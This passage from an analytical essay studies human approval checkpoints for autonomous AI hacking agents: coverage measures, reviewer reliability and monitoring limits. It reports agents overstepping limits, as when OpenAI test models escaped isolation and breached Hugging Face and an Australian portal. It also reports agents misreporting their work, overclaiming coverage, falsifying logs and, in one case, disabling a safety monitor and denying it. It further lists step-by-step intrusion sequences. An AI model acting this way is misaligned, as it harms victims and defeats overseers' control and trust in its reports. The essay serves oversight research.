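To be useful, the measure must count an act as covered only if the approval request describes it, at least by kind. One approval of a request to copy three named databases then covers three acts, while approval of a request to "proceed" may cover none. Under a looser rule, the launch approval would cover everything that follows, and every operation would have full coverage because somebody has to launch it.

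Suppose agents commit 20 harmful acts. They break into one network, log in to 15 machines with stolen passwords, create one hidden account, copy two databases and wipe one server. One commander requires the agents to get approval for each of the 15 logins. Another requires approval only for the break-in and the wipe. The first commander has 75 percent coverage and the second has 10 percent, but only the second can stop the agents from wiping the server.

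A plain count is misleading here because it gives a login the same weight as a wiped server. The position of the checkpoints matters much more than their number. If the wipe counts as 50 units of harm (an invented figure) and every other act counts as one, the operation does 69 units of harm. The first commander's 15 approvals cover 22 percent of that harm, and the second commander's two cover 74 percent.

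People will disagree about the weights, but an act should weigh more if it is hard to undo or its effects can spread widely. This is a rough ranking, from least to most serious.

| Act | How hard it is to undo | How far the effects can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Usually nothing to undo | The scanned machines, if they are fragile |
| Breaking in | The victim can close the hole and rebuild the machine | One machine at first |
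| Using stolen credentials | The victim can change them, after finding out which ones | Every machine that accepts them |
| Creating a hidden account | Easy once somebody finds it, which may take months | Anyone who later learns of it |
| Copying data out | Impossible | Anyone the thief shares it with |
| Altering or deleting data | Depends on good backups and on noticing the change | Everyone who relies on the data |
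| Disabling equipment | Days to months; injuries may be permanent | Customers, patients and connected services |
| Releasing software that spreads by itself | Nobody can recall every copy | Any connected network, including the attacker's own |

The two criteria sometimes conflict. Nobody can undo a theft, but it may affect only one company. A deleted file, on the other hand, may be restored within an hour. The order also depends on the target, since scanning an old industrial controller could do more harm than copying a public document.

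None of the three approvals that Anthropic listed for GTG-1002 was about creating a hidden account.

### What Claude had done before each approval

Anthropic set out two examples from the campaign step by step, so it is possible to check which harms a refusal would have prevented.

In the first, Claude tested its exploit on the victim's live system and confirmed that it worked before stopping for approval. Claude used the exploit to establish itself inside the network only after the operator approved.

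The test may itself have been a crime, and it could have alerted the victim or disrupted a fragile machine. But a refusal would still have prevented lasting access and everything that depended on it, so this checkpoint was fairly well placed. The approval also allowed more than the break-in. Claude went on to map the network's internal services and look for administrators' pages, and Anthropic lists no further human action in that example.

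The second example, the database theft, is worse. Claude took nine steps before the only human action listed:

1. It logged in with stolen credentials.
2. It mapped the database and searched the tables of user accounts.
3. It extracted account details and scrambled passwords.
4. It identified the accounts with the most privileges.
5. It created a hidden account as a lasting way back in.
6. It downloaded the complete results to a "local system".
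7. It searched the data for intelligence value.
8. It sorted the data by sensitivity and usefulness.
9. It wrote a summary.

The operator then reviewed the findings and approved what to take. If we count the login, the extraction, the hidden account, the download and the final transfer as the harmful acts, this approval covered one of the five. An earlier approval of the stolen credentials may also have covered the login, which would bring the total to two.

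Anthropic does not specify whether "local system" means a machine inside the victim's network or the attackers' own machine. In the first case, a refusal at the last approval point would have kept the data from leaving. In the second, the data had already been stolen, and the operator was only deciding what to keep or pass on. Anthropic elsewhere describes the decision as covering both the extent of the theft and the retention of data, which would fit either reading.

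A refusal would not have removed the hidden account in either case. The operator could have ordered Claude to delete it, but the victim would have been exposed until then. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed lasting access to other teams once it had met the goals of the first intrusions. Those teams may have used accounts like this one.

A government could improve this design by adding an approval before the agents create any account and moving the last checkpoint ahead of the download. But the approver would then know less when deciding. Claude sorted the data after downloading it, so an earlier request could describe the database's structure but not much of its contents.

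Even a well-placed checkpoint covers only what its designers expected. An operation can go beyond what a person approved when the target changes, an agent interprets its task broadly, or the effects spread.

### When the target changes

A target can change after it is approved, as when the hospital system moved onto one of the planner's ten servers. Companies also sell subsidiaries, and cloud providers reassign internet addresses from one customer to another. An agent with permission to enter an address could therefore enter someone else's system while following its instructions.

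The risk grows with the time since the approval. Claude kept track of GTG-1002's operations across sessions that lasted several days, so the operators could resume a campaign without reconstructing it by hand. But this also meant that new work could rely on information that was days old. A human team returning after three days would probably have had to check the network again before acting.

The reasons for an operation can also change. If two governments agree to a ceasefire on Wednesday, an intrusion approved on Monday may be a serious mistake even though the target network hasn't changed.

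### When an agent reads its task broadly

The clearest examples of agents exceeding a task come from AI companies' own tests and training. In July 2026, several OpenAI models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws, and were supposed to have no direct internet access. They reached the internet anyway, inferred that the AI company Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke into its servers. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The models also used four accounts on four other services.

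OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives the dates. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers from 11 July. Hugging Face detected them itself and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI received a security alert about unusual activity inside its own network, and it connected that activity to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI therefore took eight days to get an alert and nine to work out that its own agents were the intruders. This broadly matches iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, in which people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained.

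In late May, one OpenAI team had already seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

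In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although no person had approved it. An approval system therefore has to verify who sent an approval, since an agent may accept any message that looks like one.

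The tasks' difficulty also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An agent that cannot succeed within its limits, and has not learned to give up, has a reason to look for solutions outside them. A military agent with orders to enter a well-defended network could be in the same position.

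The Australian case began when OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. Early on 19 June it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' medical records, and Smalley and Greig (2026) also report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that it did not access them.

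By 12 August, up to 54 days after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, OpenAI had documented the breach internally, following a review of billions of test and training runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon. When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice on 24 July about the risks that the Hugging Face incident revealed, five weeks after the portal breach, nobody had told the government about the breach.

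The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. GTG-1002's agents had already got into government agencies in 2025, so that description is accurate only if it means an agent that nobody had told to hack anything. OpenAI accepted in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that its models had accessed government sites in ways "they were not authorised to".

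Other cases followed a similar pattern. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* reports that Anthropic found comparable incidents by manually auditing more than 140,000 test runs after OpenAI's first disclosure. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies.

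These were tests and training runs, often with weaker safeguards than the public versions have, so they may exaggerate what a released model would do. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But an army that wants an agent to break into networks also has to remove some of those safeguards, because it can't use a model that refuses to hack. The test conditions may therefore be closer to a military operation than to everyday use.

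Nobody had put a checkpoint between researching medical spending and breaking into a government portal, presumably because nobody expected the research to lead to a break-in. A list of acts that need approval will miss unexpected steps like this. Listing what an agent may do and requiring approval for everything else is safer, though the agent will interrupt people more often.

### When the effects spread

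Software could do more than its authors planned long before AI agents existed. Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted around 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40,000 of them outside Iran.

Stuxnet's developers tried to limit its spread. They designed each copy on a USB stick to delete itself after infecting three computers, and they set the software to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. These limits worked badly, but the developers did succeed in restricting physical damage to particular equipment.

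NotPetya had no comparable limit on damage. The attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used, and it then spread between computers by itself and made their data unreadable. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. NotPetya also reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft, although Russia's military had released it. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

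The decision to release NotPetya was the attackers' last chance to prevent the damage at Maersk. The software then spread without further approval, so a later checkpoint in their procedures could not have stopped it.

AI agents might do better than Stuxnet and NotPetya, since an agent could recognise that it had reached a shipping company and stop. But it could also find routes that nobody had programmed, which neither Stuxnet nor NotPetya could do. Abdullahi's *ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026) raises the question of containment for the US Army's planned hacking tool, which is meant to produce versions of itself for other devices.

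### Limits that hold between approvals

Commanders can set limits that apply while nobody is deciding anything. The most common ones fail in different circumstances.

| Limit | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted targets | Blocks contact with anything else | The list is out of date, or a permitted machine also serves outsiders |
| Time limit | Ends the operation at a set hour | The harm happens sooner, or a hidden account outlasts the operation |
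| Expiring credentials | Cut off the agent's own access after a set period | The agent finds or creates other credentials |
| Live monitoring | Alerts a person or another program to unusual acts | Nobody has switched it on, or the response is too slow |
| A working stop | Halts the agents on command | The agents are out of contact, or copies are running elsewhere |

The 2026 incidents include several of these failures. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Expiring credentials alone would not have been enough, because the agents found other people's credentials on the internet. OpenAI had also tried to isolate the agents, so even a technical barrier outside the model can fail if the model is good at finding flaws. Enforcing limits outside the agent is still better than relying on its instructions, but a commander needs more than one barrier.

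Speed makes monitoring difficult. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been a great improvement in July. But GTG-1002's agents sustained several operations per second at their peak, and even two per second would add up to 3,600 in half an hour. Most would probably be trivial, but one could delete a backup. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically, which makes sense when the harm could happen before a person has read the alert.

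The US Army is asking for similar features in agents that will defend its own networks. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes requirements for a "master kill switch" that halts pending autonomous actions within seconds, an "undo" function, and a complete record of every action. Administrators must also be able to adjust the confidence threshold for certain actions. These requirements are sensible, and the undo function is realistic because the Army controls the machines. If an agent wrongly blocks an address on the Army's network, an administrator can unblock it. An attacker has much less power to restore someone else's system and cannot undo a theft.

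The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises users to avoid giving agents broad access and to have a person review, approve and monitor their actions. This is good advice for an office, but it is hard to follow when agents must run inside an air-gapped network or stay silent because any message to their operators could expose them. The operators then cannot monitor the agents live or stop them remotely. Cutting off the agents' access to their AI model, as Anthropic did by banning GTG-1002's accounts, also fails if the software includes its own model.

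Only limits built into the software are left, such as a list of targets, an expiry time and rules for shutting itself down. Stuxnet's expiry date shows that such a limit can work without any contact, though the date came late, two years after Stuxnet was discovered. Designers could add a second program that monitors the agent and shuts it down if it behaves strangely, but this would sometimes end a good operation. They would also have to make the shutdown easy for the owner to trigger and hard for the victim, who would have a strong reason to look for it.

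If the designers cannot do this, the commander should approve a smaller operation. An agent that will be out of contact for a week needs narrower limits than one that somebody can stop in ten seconds, even if both have the same target and the same number of approvals.

### Whether autonomy makes escalation more likely

*When AI Runs the Operations*, published in Just Security, summarises a 2026 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The researchers are worried about what they call "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". Such a system could run a whole campaign without human supervision, from setting up its own infrastructure to evading defenders, and could do at least as much as ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. GTG-1002's system does not meet this definition, if only because it needed people at its checkpoints. Based on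 trends up to early 2026, the researchers thought that systems which do meet it might be feasible before 2030. The July incidents suggest that they may arrive sooner.

They argue that autonomous agents could increase the risk of escalation, in which states respond to each other with increasing force. Rival states have hacked each other for decades with little serious escalation, partly because people ran the operations carefully and could pause, redirect or abort them. Autonomous agents would allow more operations against military systems, and people understand less well how these agents fail. More operations mean more chances for one to spread or be mistaken for something else.

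The researchers worry most about nuclear weapons. Some military networks carry both conventional and nuclear communications, so an agent sent to disrupt the conventional ones could also affect the nuclear ones. The victim might think the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike. A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about 25 minutes, which leaves very little time to find out whether an intrusion was a mistake.

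They propose that states promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems and confirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure and civilian targets also cover these agents. They want the United States to require executive-level authorisation and documented risk assessments for high-risk offensive operations, much as the rules on covert action already do for other sensitive operations. This would reverse some of the delegation since 2018.

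Requiring approval from a more senior official would not improve coverage by itself. A president who approves a launch has no more power than a colonel to stop an agent that is out of contact. The risk assessment is the more useful part of the proposal, because somebody would have to write down where the agents could spread, how long they could run unsupervised and who could stop them. An official could then refuse an operation if the answers were poor.

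The strongest evidence against the escalation argument is the long record of restraint, which the researchers themselves accept. Erica and Shawn Lonergan, who wrote a book on the subject, argue that cyber operations rarely escalate, partly because their effects are usually limited and uncertain. States also have hotlines and diplomats, and they know how much damage a war would do. The NotPetya software was beyond its operators' control, yet no government treated it as grounds for war. This weakens the view that human control is what has kept the peace.

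So autonomy by itself probably won't make states much more willing to fight over ordinary cyber damage. The record is less reassuring about a nuclear crisis, because governments had months to decide how to respond to NotPetya. There are also few past cases in which the attacking government did not know what its own software was doing. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were the ones inside Hugging Face. A government in that position could deny in good faith an attack its agents were still carrying out, and it would have no reason to order them to stop.

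## What separates a decision from a rubber stamp

An approval checkpoint can come at the right moment and still prevent nothing, because the person there may approve every request. The captain who approved all 300 of her agents' requests, and would have approved disabling a hospital, was clearly rubber-stamping. It is harder to tell whether GTG-1002's operators were making decisions when they read for two to ten minutes and then approved.

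### How to measure a review

A reviewer has some chance, h, of refusing a request that deserves refusal, and some chance, f, of refusing an acceptable one. The review is a rubber stamp when h equals f, because a refusal then carries no information about the request's merit. The letters stand for "hit" and "false alarm", terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring AI systems as a task of this kind, in which a person gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in.

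This definition is broader than the everyday one. It covers the captain, whose h and f are both zero, as well as someone who refuses everything and someone who tosses a coin. It even covers an alert and honest officer if nothing she sees distinguishes good requests from bad ones.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that agents make 100 requests and that 5 of them deserve refusal.

| Reviewer | h | f | Bad requests stopped, of 5 | Good requests refused, of 95 | Approval rate |
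|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.05 | 4 | about 5 | about 91% |
| Refuses a random tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 on average | 9.5 on average | 90% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect reviewer approves more requests than the one who refuses at random, so we can't judge a reviewer by a high approval rate alone. It is more useful to compare how often the requests they refuse are bad. About 46 percent of the requests the careful reviewer refuses are bad, compared with 5 percent of those refused at random, which is the same as the rate among all requests.

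It is hard to estimate h for an operation with few approvals. If 5 percent of requests are bad, a campaign with six approvals has about a 74 percent chance of containing no bad requests. Its records would then show six approvals and no mistakes, whether the reviewer was careful or inattentive. The organisation could test the reviewer by inserting requests that should be refused and checking whether they are.

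The purpose of a review determines which requests should be refused. GTG-1002's operators presumably wanted to avoid break-ins that would fail or expose them, and they may have been good at spotting those. But the same reviews could have been a rubber stamp if judged by whether they spared anyone who should have been left alone. A government therefore has to decide whether its reviewers are checking that an operation will work, that it is lawful, or that it will not start a diplomatic crisis, because a reviewer can be good at one of these checks and useless at another.

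Even a good reviewer can refuse only the requests that arrive. The share of harmful acts that review stops is coverage (the share that need approval beforehand) times h (the share of those requests that the reviewer refuses). With coverage of 0.3 and an h of 0.8, review stops 24% of harmful acts, so about three-quarters still go ahead. A perfect reviewer would stop only 30%. Doubling the coverage would raise the figure to 48% if the reviewer stayed as careful, but if the extra requests lowered h to 0.4, it would stay at 24%.

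### When a checkpoint is worth having

Reviews take time, and reviewers sometimes refuse things they should have allowed. A checkpoint is better than letting every request through when

p·h·L > (1 − p)·f·B + k

Here p is the share of requests that are bad, L is the loss from a bad act, B is the value lost by refusing a good request, and k is the loss from doing a review, including the delay. The left side is the loss the review prevents on an average request. The right side is the value lost to mistaken refusals, plus k.

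For the careful reviewer above, suppose a good request is worth 10 units and a review uses up 1. The right side is then about 1.5, so the checkpoint is worth having if a bad act does more than about 37 units of harm. If a bad act does 100 units of harm, she should refuse any request she thinks has more than about a 9 percent chance of being bad, which means refusing many that are probably fine.

A government could also forbid the act altogether. With the same numbers, a ban becomes better than the checkpoint once the harm from a bad act exceeds about 800 units, because the careful reviewer still approves one bad request in five. A ban may be the better choice for software that spreads by itself. A government that would not accept one in five disastrous requests getting through should not rely on a reviewer of this quality.

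A rubber stamp is never the best of these options. The commander would do better to allow every request if the average one does more good than harm, and to refuse every request if it does more harm than good. Either policy saves k. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, makes the same point about reviews that people cannot carry out properly: "we have simply added latency."

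The essay is mostly about defence, where k can be large. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it fell below one day in 2026. A patch that waits overnight for a reviewer may arrive too late. Delay mattered much less to GTG-1002's operators, because a ten-minute review after hours of preparation hardly slowed them down.

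The formula doesn't account for the fact that people may prepare requests more carefully if they expect somebody to read them, which might lower p even if the checkpoint never refuses anything. This effect probably fades once people notice that every request is approved, and there is less reason to expect it from an AI agent.

### What keeps a review from becoming a rubber stamp

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person who oversees an AI system needs enough power over what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. At a checkpoint, knowledge depends on relevant information, time and skill, while power depends on real alternatives, authority to refuse, and a refusal that takes effect. This section covers information last because it needs the most explanation.

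**Time.** Many rules on AI assume that reviewers can examine what they approve "however much output there is to approve", as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) puts it. The Cipher Brief's essay gives an apparent counterexample. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli officers in Gaza were under such pressure to strike quickly that they could not properly check the target lists produced by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli military has disputed this account and said that its analysts examine targets independently. A hurried reviewer might still notice an absurd target but would miss a plausible mistake. So h can be high for obvious errors but no better than f for subtle ones, which are the errors the operation most needs a reviewer to catch.

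**Skill.** The same essay describes Microsoft's "digital escorts", whom ProPublica reported on in 2025. Engineers in China maintained cloud systems for the US government, but because of Pentagon restrictions, American escorts entered the changes for them. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the changes. They had the code in front of them, so more information would not have helped much. A reviewer needs to understand what an exploit could break, even if she couldn't write one herself.

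An approval is a decision only if the reviewer has real alternatives. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that are merely unattractive from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Suppose an agent asks to break in tonight, after months of preparation, through a flaw that the victim will fix tomorrow. Refusing would waste the months of work, but it is still a real option. It would become a pseudo-option if the agent then found another way in and used it without asking. A list of plans gives the reviewer little more choice than a yes-or-no question if the agent offers its preferred plan alongside two hopeless ones.

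A lieutenant may have formal authority to refuse an operation and still find it hard to use. Suppose she has to write a report after each refusal, but not after an approval, for a general who wants the operation to go ahead. Sterz and colleagues warn that a duty like this can lead people to let through outputs they would otherwise override. Requiring a short reason for either decision would be fairer. Sterz and colleagues also warn about people who oversee a system while depending on its results for another part of their job. GTG-1002's operators are an extreme example, because they wanted the break-ins to succeed.

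**A refusal that takes effect.** According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, an agent may complete an action before the monitoring software flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo earlier actions. A refusal that comes too late should not count towards h, and neither should one that the agent can get around by asking again. If a reviewer has an independent 80 percent chance of refusing a bad request each time, the chance of refusing it three times in a row is only 51 percent. The software therefore has to block repeated requests, including reworded ones, which are harder to block.

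### When the reviewer sees only the agent's account

A reviewer with plenty of time, skill and authority can still lack useful information. GTG-1002's operators reviewed findings and recommendations that Claude had written about its own work, and Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries.

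Some of these errors would show up quickly, as when a false password fails at the first login. The dangerous ones cause no visible failure. Suppose an agent opens 3 of the 400 folders on a server and reports that the server contains old marketing material. The summary would be the same if the other 397 contained patients' records. A reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell the two cases apart, however carefully she reads it.

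This limits h. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the problem is visible in the summary for 40 percent of bad requests, and that the other 60 percent look exactly like acceptable ones. A reviewer who refuses every request with a visible problem and 5 percent of the rest has an h of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.43. To raise it to 0.8, she would have to refuse two-thirds of the requests that look fine, including two-thirds of the acceptable ones. If problems are never visible in the summaries, h equals f, and even the most conscientious reviewer is a rubber stamp.

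There is now much evidence that agents' reports about their own work are unreliable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents running on twelve AI models to review sets of files and report how much they had covered, then compared the reports with logs of what the agents had opened. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8 percent of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap.

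Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had at least opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their readers knew that the review might have overlooked defects.

These rates are probably too high for agents' work in general, since Smyth and colleagues designed large, tedious tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. Searching a company's network is also large and tedious, though, so an intrusion may be closer to their tests than most office work is. GTG-1002 also divided its work among many instances of Claude, but dividing the work does not solve the problem. When the researchers required agents to delegate part of the work to other agents, the agents covered more files, but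 for every model tested this way, at least 83 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

Reports from ordinary use are better but still poor. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for real software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 percent of them. Many of the errors it describes accompanied real work. One agent reported that a new fix was running and healthy, but the successful health check was for the previous version. A reviewer who saw that the check was real could easily have believed the whole report.

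In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3 percent of user reports of agent failures described an agent misstating what it had done, and 3.2 percent described an agent misstating the state of the system it was working in. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and then falsely denied doing so to the user, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

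An agent's admissions of failure or incomplete work seem more reliable than its claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reviewer with ten minutes should spend most of them checking claims of success.

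### Raw logs, independent checks and a second AI

A reviewer can make a better decision after seeing what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes the plan and the report, which the agent writes, from the log of the tools it used. The log is better evidence because it records actions as they happen, but nobody can read all of it in time. If an agent carried out one operation per second for four hours, the log would have 14,400 entries, and a reviewer with ten minutes would have to read 24 of them every second.

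A log can also show that a command finished without showing whether it had the intended result. Yang and colleagues could not settle 56 of 395 disputed claims from the records, although they had far more than ten minutes. Agents can also tamper with logs. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that found clear signs of falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Separate software that the agent cannot alter should therefore keep the log.

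Some tools link each claim in a report to the part of the log that supports it, so a reviewer could check the three most important claims in a few minutes. This would help less with omissions, because if a report doesn't mention the unopened folders, the reviewer has no claim about them to check. The approval form could include a field for the number of folders the agent opened, which the software would fill in from the log.

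An independent check goes further. Someone other than the agent tests its account by looking up who owns an address, trying a password or opening a few folders at random. How much this helps depends on how much they check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short AI-written financial briefs for a single planted wrong figure. Without lookups it caught none of the errors, so its h was zero and its review was at best a rubber stamp. It caught 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line.

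Independent checks are harder in a cyber operation than in accounting. Looking up an address in a public register is easy, but testing a password means logging in to the victim's system, which may alert the victim and may itself need approval. The attacking side may also be unable to see what a server contains before breaking in. In that case, the reviewer can approve only a first look, under strict limits, and require a second approval once there is something to check.

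A second AI can read far more of the log than a person can. Yang and colleagues built one that compared each claim in a report with the agent's full record. It flagged 87 percent of the false claims and about 2 percent of the true ones, which are good values for h and f. When they just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it flagged 60 percent of the false ones and about 4 percent of the true ones. So a commander who adds an AI reviewer with a one-line instruction may get much weaker checking than the technology can provide. Even the better version was tested on software projects with good records. Yang and colleagues also warn that training agents against such a detector could teach them to evade it.

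Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of bad requests independently, only 4 percent will get past both, but if they miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two humans and 5.1 percent for an AI and a human. These figures measure what reviewers noticed, not what they missed, but they are a reason to pair an AI reviewer with a person instead of another AI.

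*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an AI monitor that OpenAI has used to examine an agent's whole run for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. A reviewer who sees one request at a time could miss the pattern in an attack split across many requests, like GTG-1002's. The monitor can pause the work, and the user then decides whether to continue. OpenAI's guide for developers also advises keeping human approval for consequential actions, because the company expects the monitoring to miss some problems and flag some legitimate work. The user needs to see the part of the log that triggered the alert, because someone who reads only the monitor's summary is still relying on an AI's account of what happened.

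## How well people review what machines propose

A reviewer with good information can still approve a bad request. Researchers and AI companies have recently begun to measure how often this happens when people supervise AI agents. They mostly tested programmers and ordinary computer users, so the results may not apply to trained military hackers. But the people tested performed poorly enough that a government should test its own reviewers before relying on them.

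### Experiments with people supervising agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with Claude Code and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, one of the approval prompts contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

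Anthropic published these figures to justify giving the job to an automated reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so people guarding their own systems may do better. But fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on.

The testers also caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

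People did better in a browser game where they were told to look for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 decisions by players under time pressure. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, far more than in real work. The threat that players missed most often was a command that ran a script with a harmless name. The game displayed the script's suspicious contents just above the prompt, but 64.7 percent still approved the command. Players also refused many harmless commands, and 45 percent blocked a routine deletion of old build files.

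Subtle errors are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 percent of these errors in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

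A clearer display may not help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. Their final design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. Samples this small might not reveal a modest improvement in accuracy, but the rise in confidence is a bad sign for plans to fix a checkpoint with a better summary screen.

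The study closest to an offensive cyber operation is about penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to attack identical copies of a test network. They paired participants by experience and let one person in each pair use an AI agent. Those with the agent found 15.3 security problems on average, compared with 5.6 for the others. They also went outside the permitted targets far more often, making 505 out-of-scope attempts compared with 8. Fifteen of the 20 people with the agent did so at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 without AI.

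Some of that difference must come from the agents doing more work in the same time. But out-of-scope attempts rose 63-fold, while findings rose nearly threefold. Four people accounted for 87 percent of the attempts, though most of the others with agents also had at least one.

The people who supervised an agent in this study intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight and a half minutes each, far more often than GTG-1002's operators gave approvals. In just under half of the interventions, they told the agent what to do next, and only 17 percent included an approval. The same agent working alone made 73 out-of-scope attempts, and 16 of the 20 people who supervised one had fewer. So supervision probably helped in most cases, but people who did the hacking themselves kept to the limits much better than people who supervised an agent.

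### What users approve in everyday work

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its requests to run a command or take a similar step. That rate does not by itself show carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presents, perhaps because they look harder at plans, or perhaps because they have more opinions about how to do a job than about whether to run one command.

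A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the approval prompts switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that people who keep approving requests may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and not because they trust the agent more. It describes one person who had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit.

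*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

OpenAI's figures may explain why people switch the approval prompts off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the company's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 agent actions would have needed a person's approval. An automated reviewer checked those 720 instead and refused 7. If it judged correctly, a person in its place would have had to find about one bad request in every hundred.

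### Automation bias and rare mistakes

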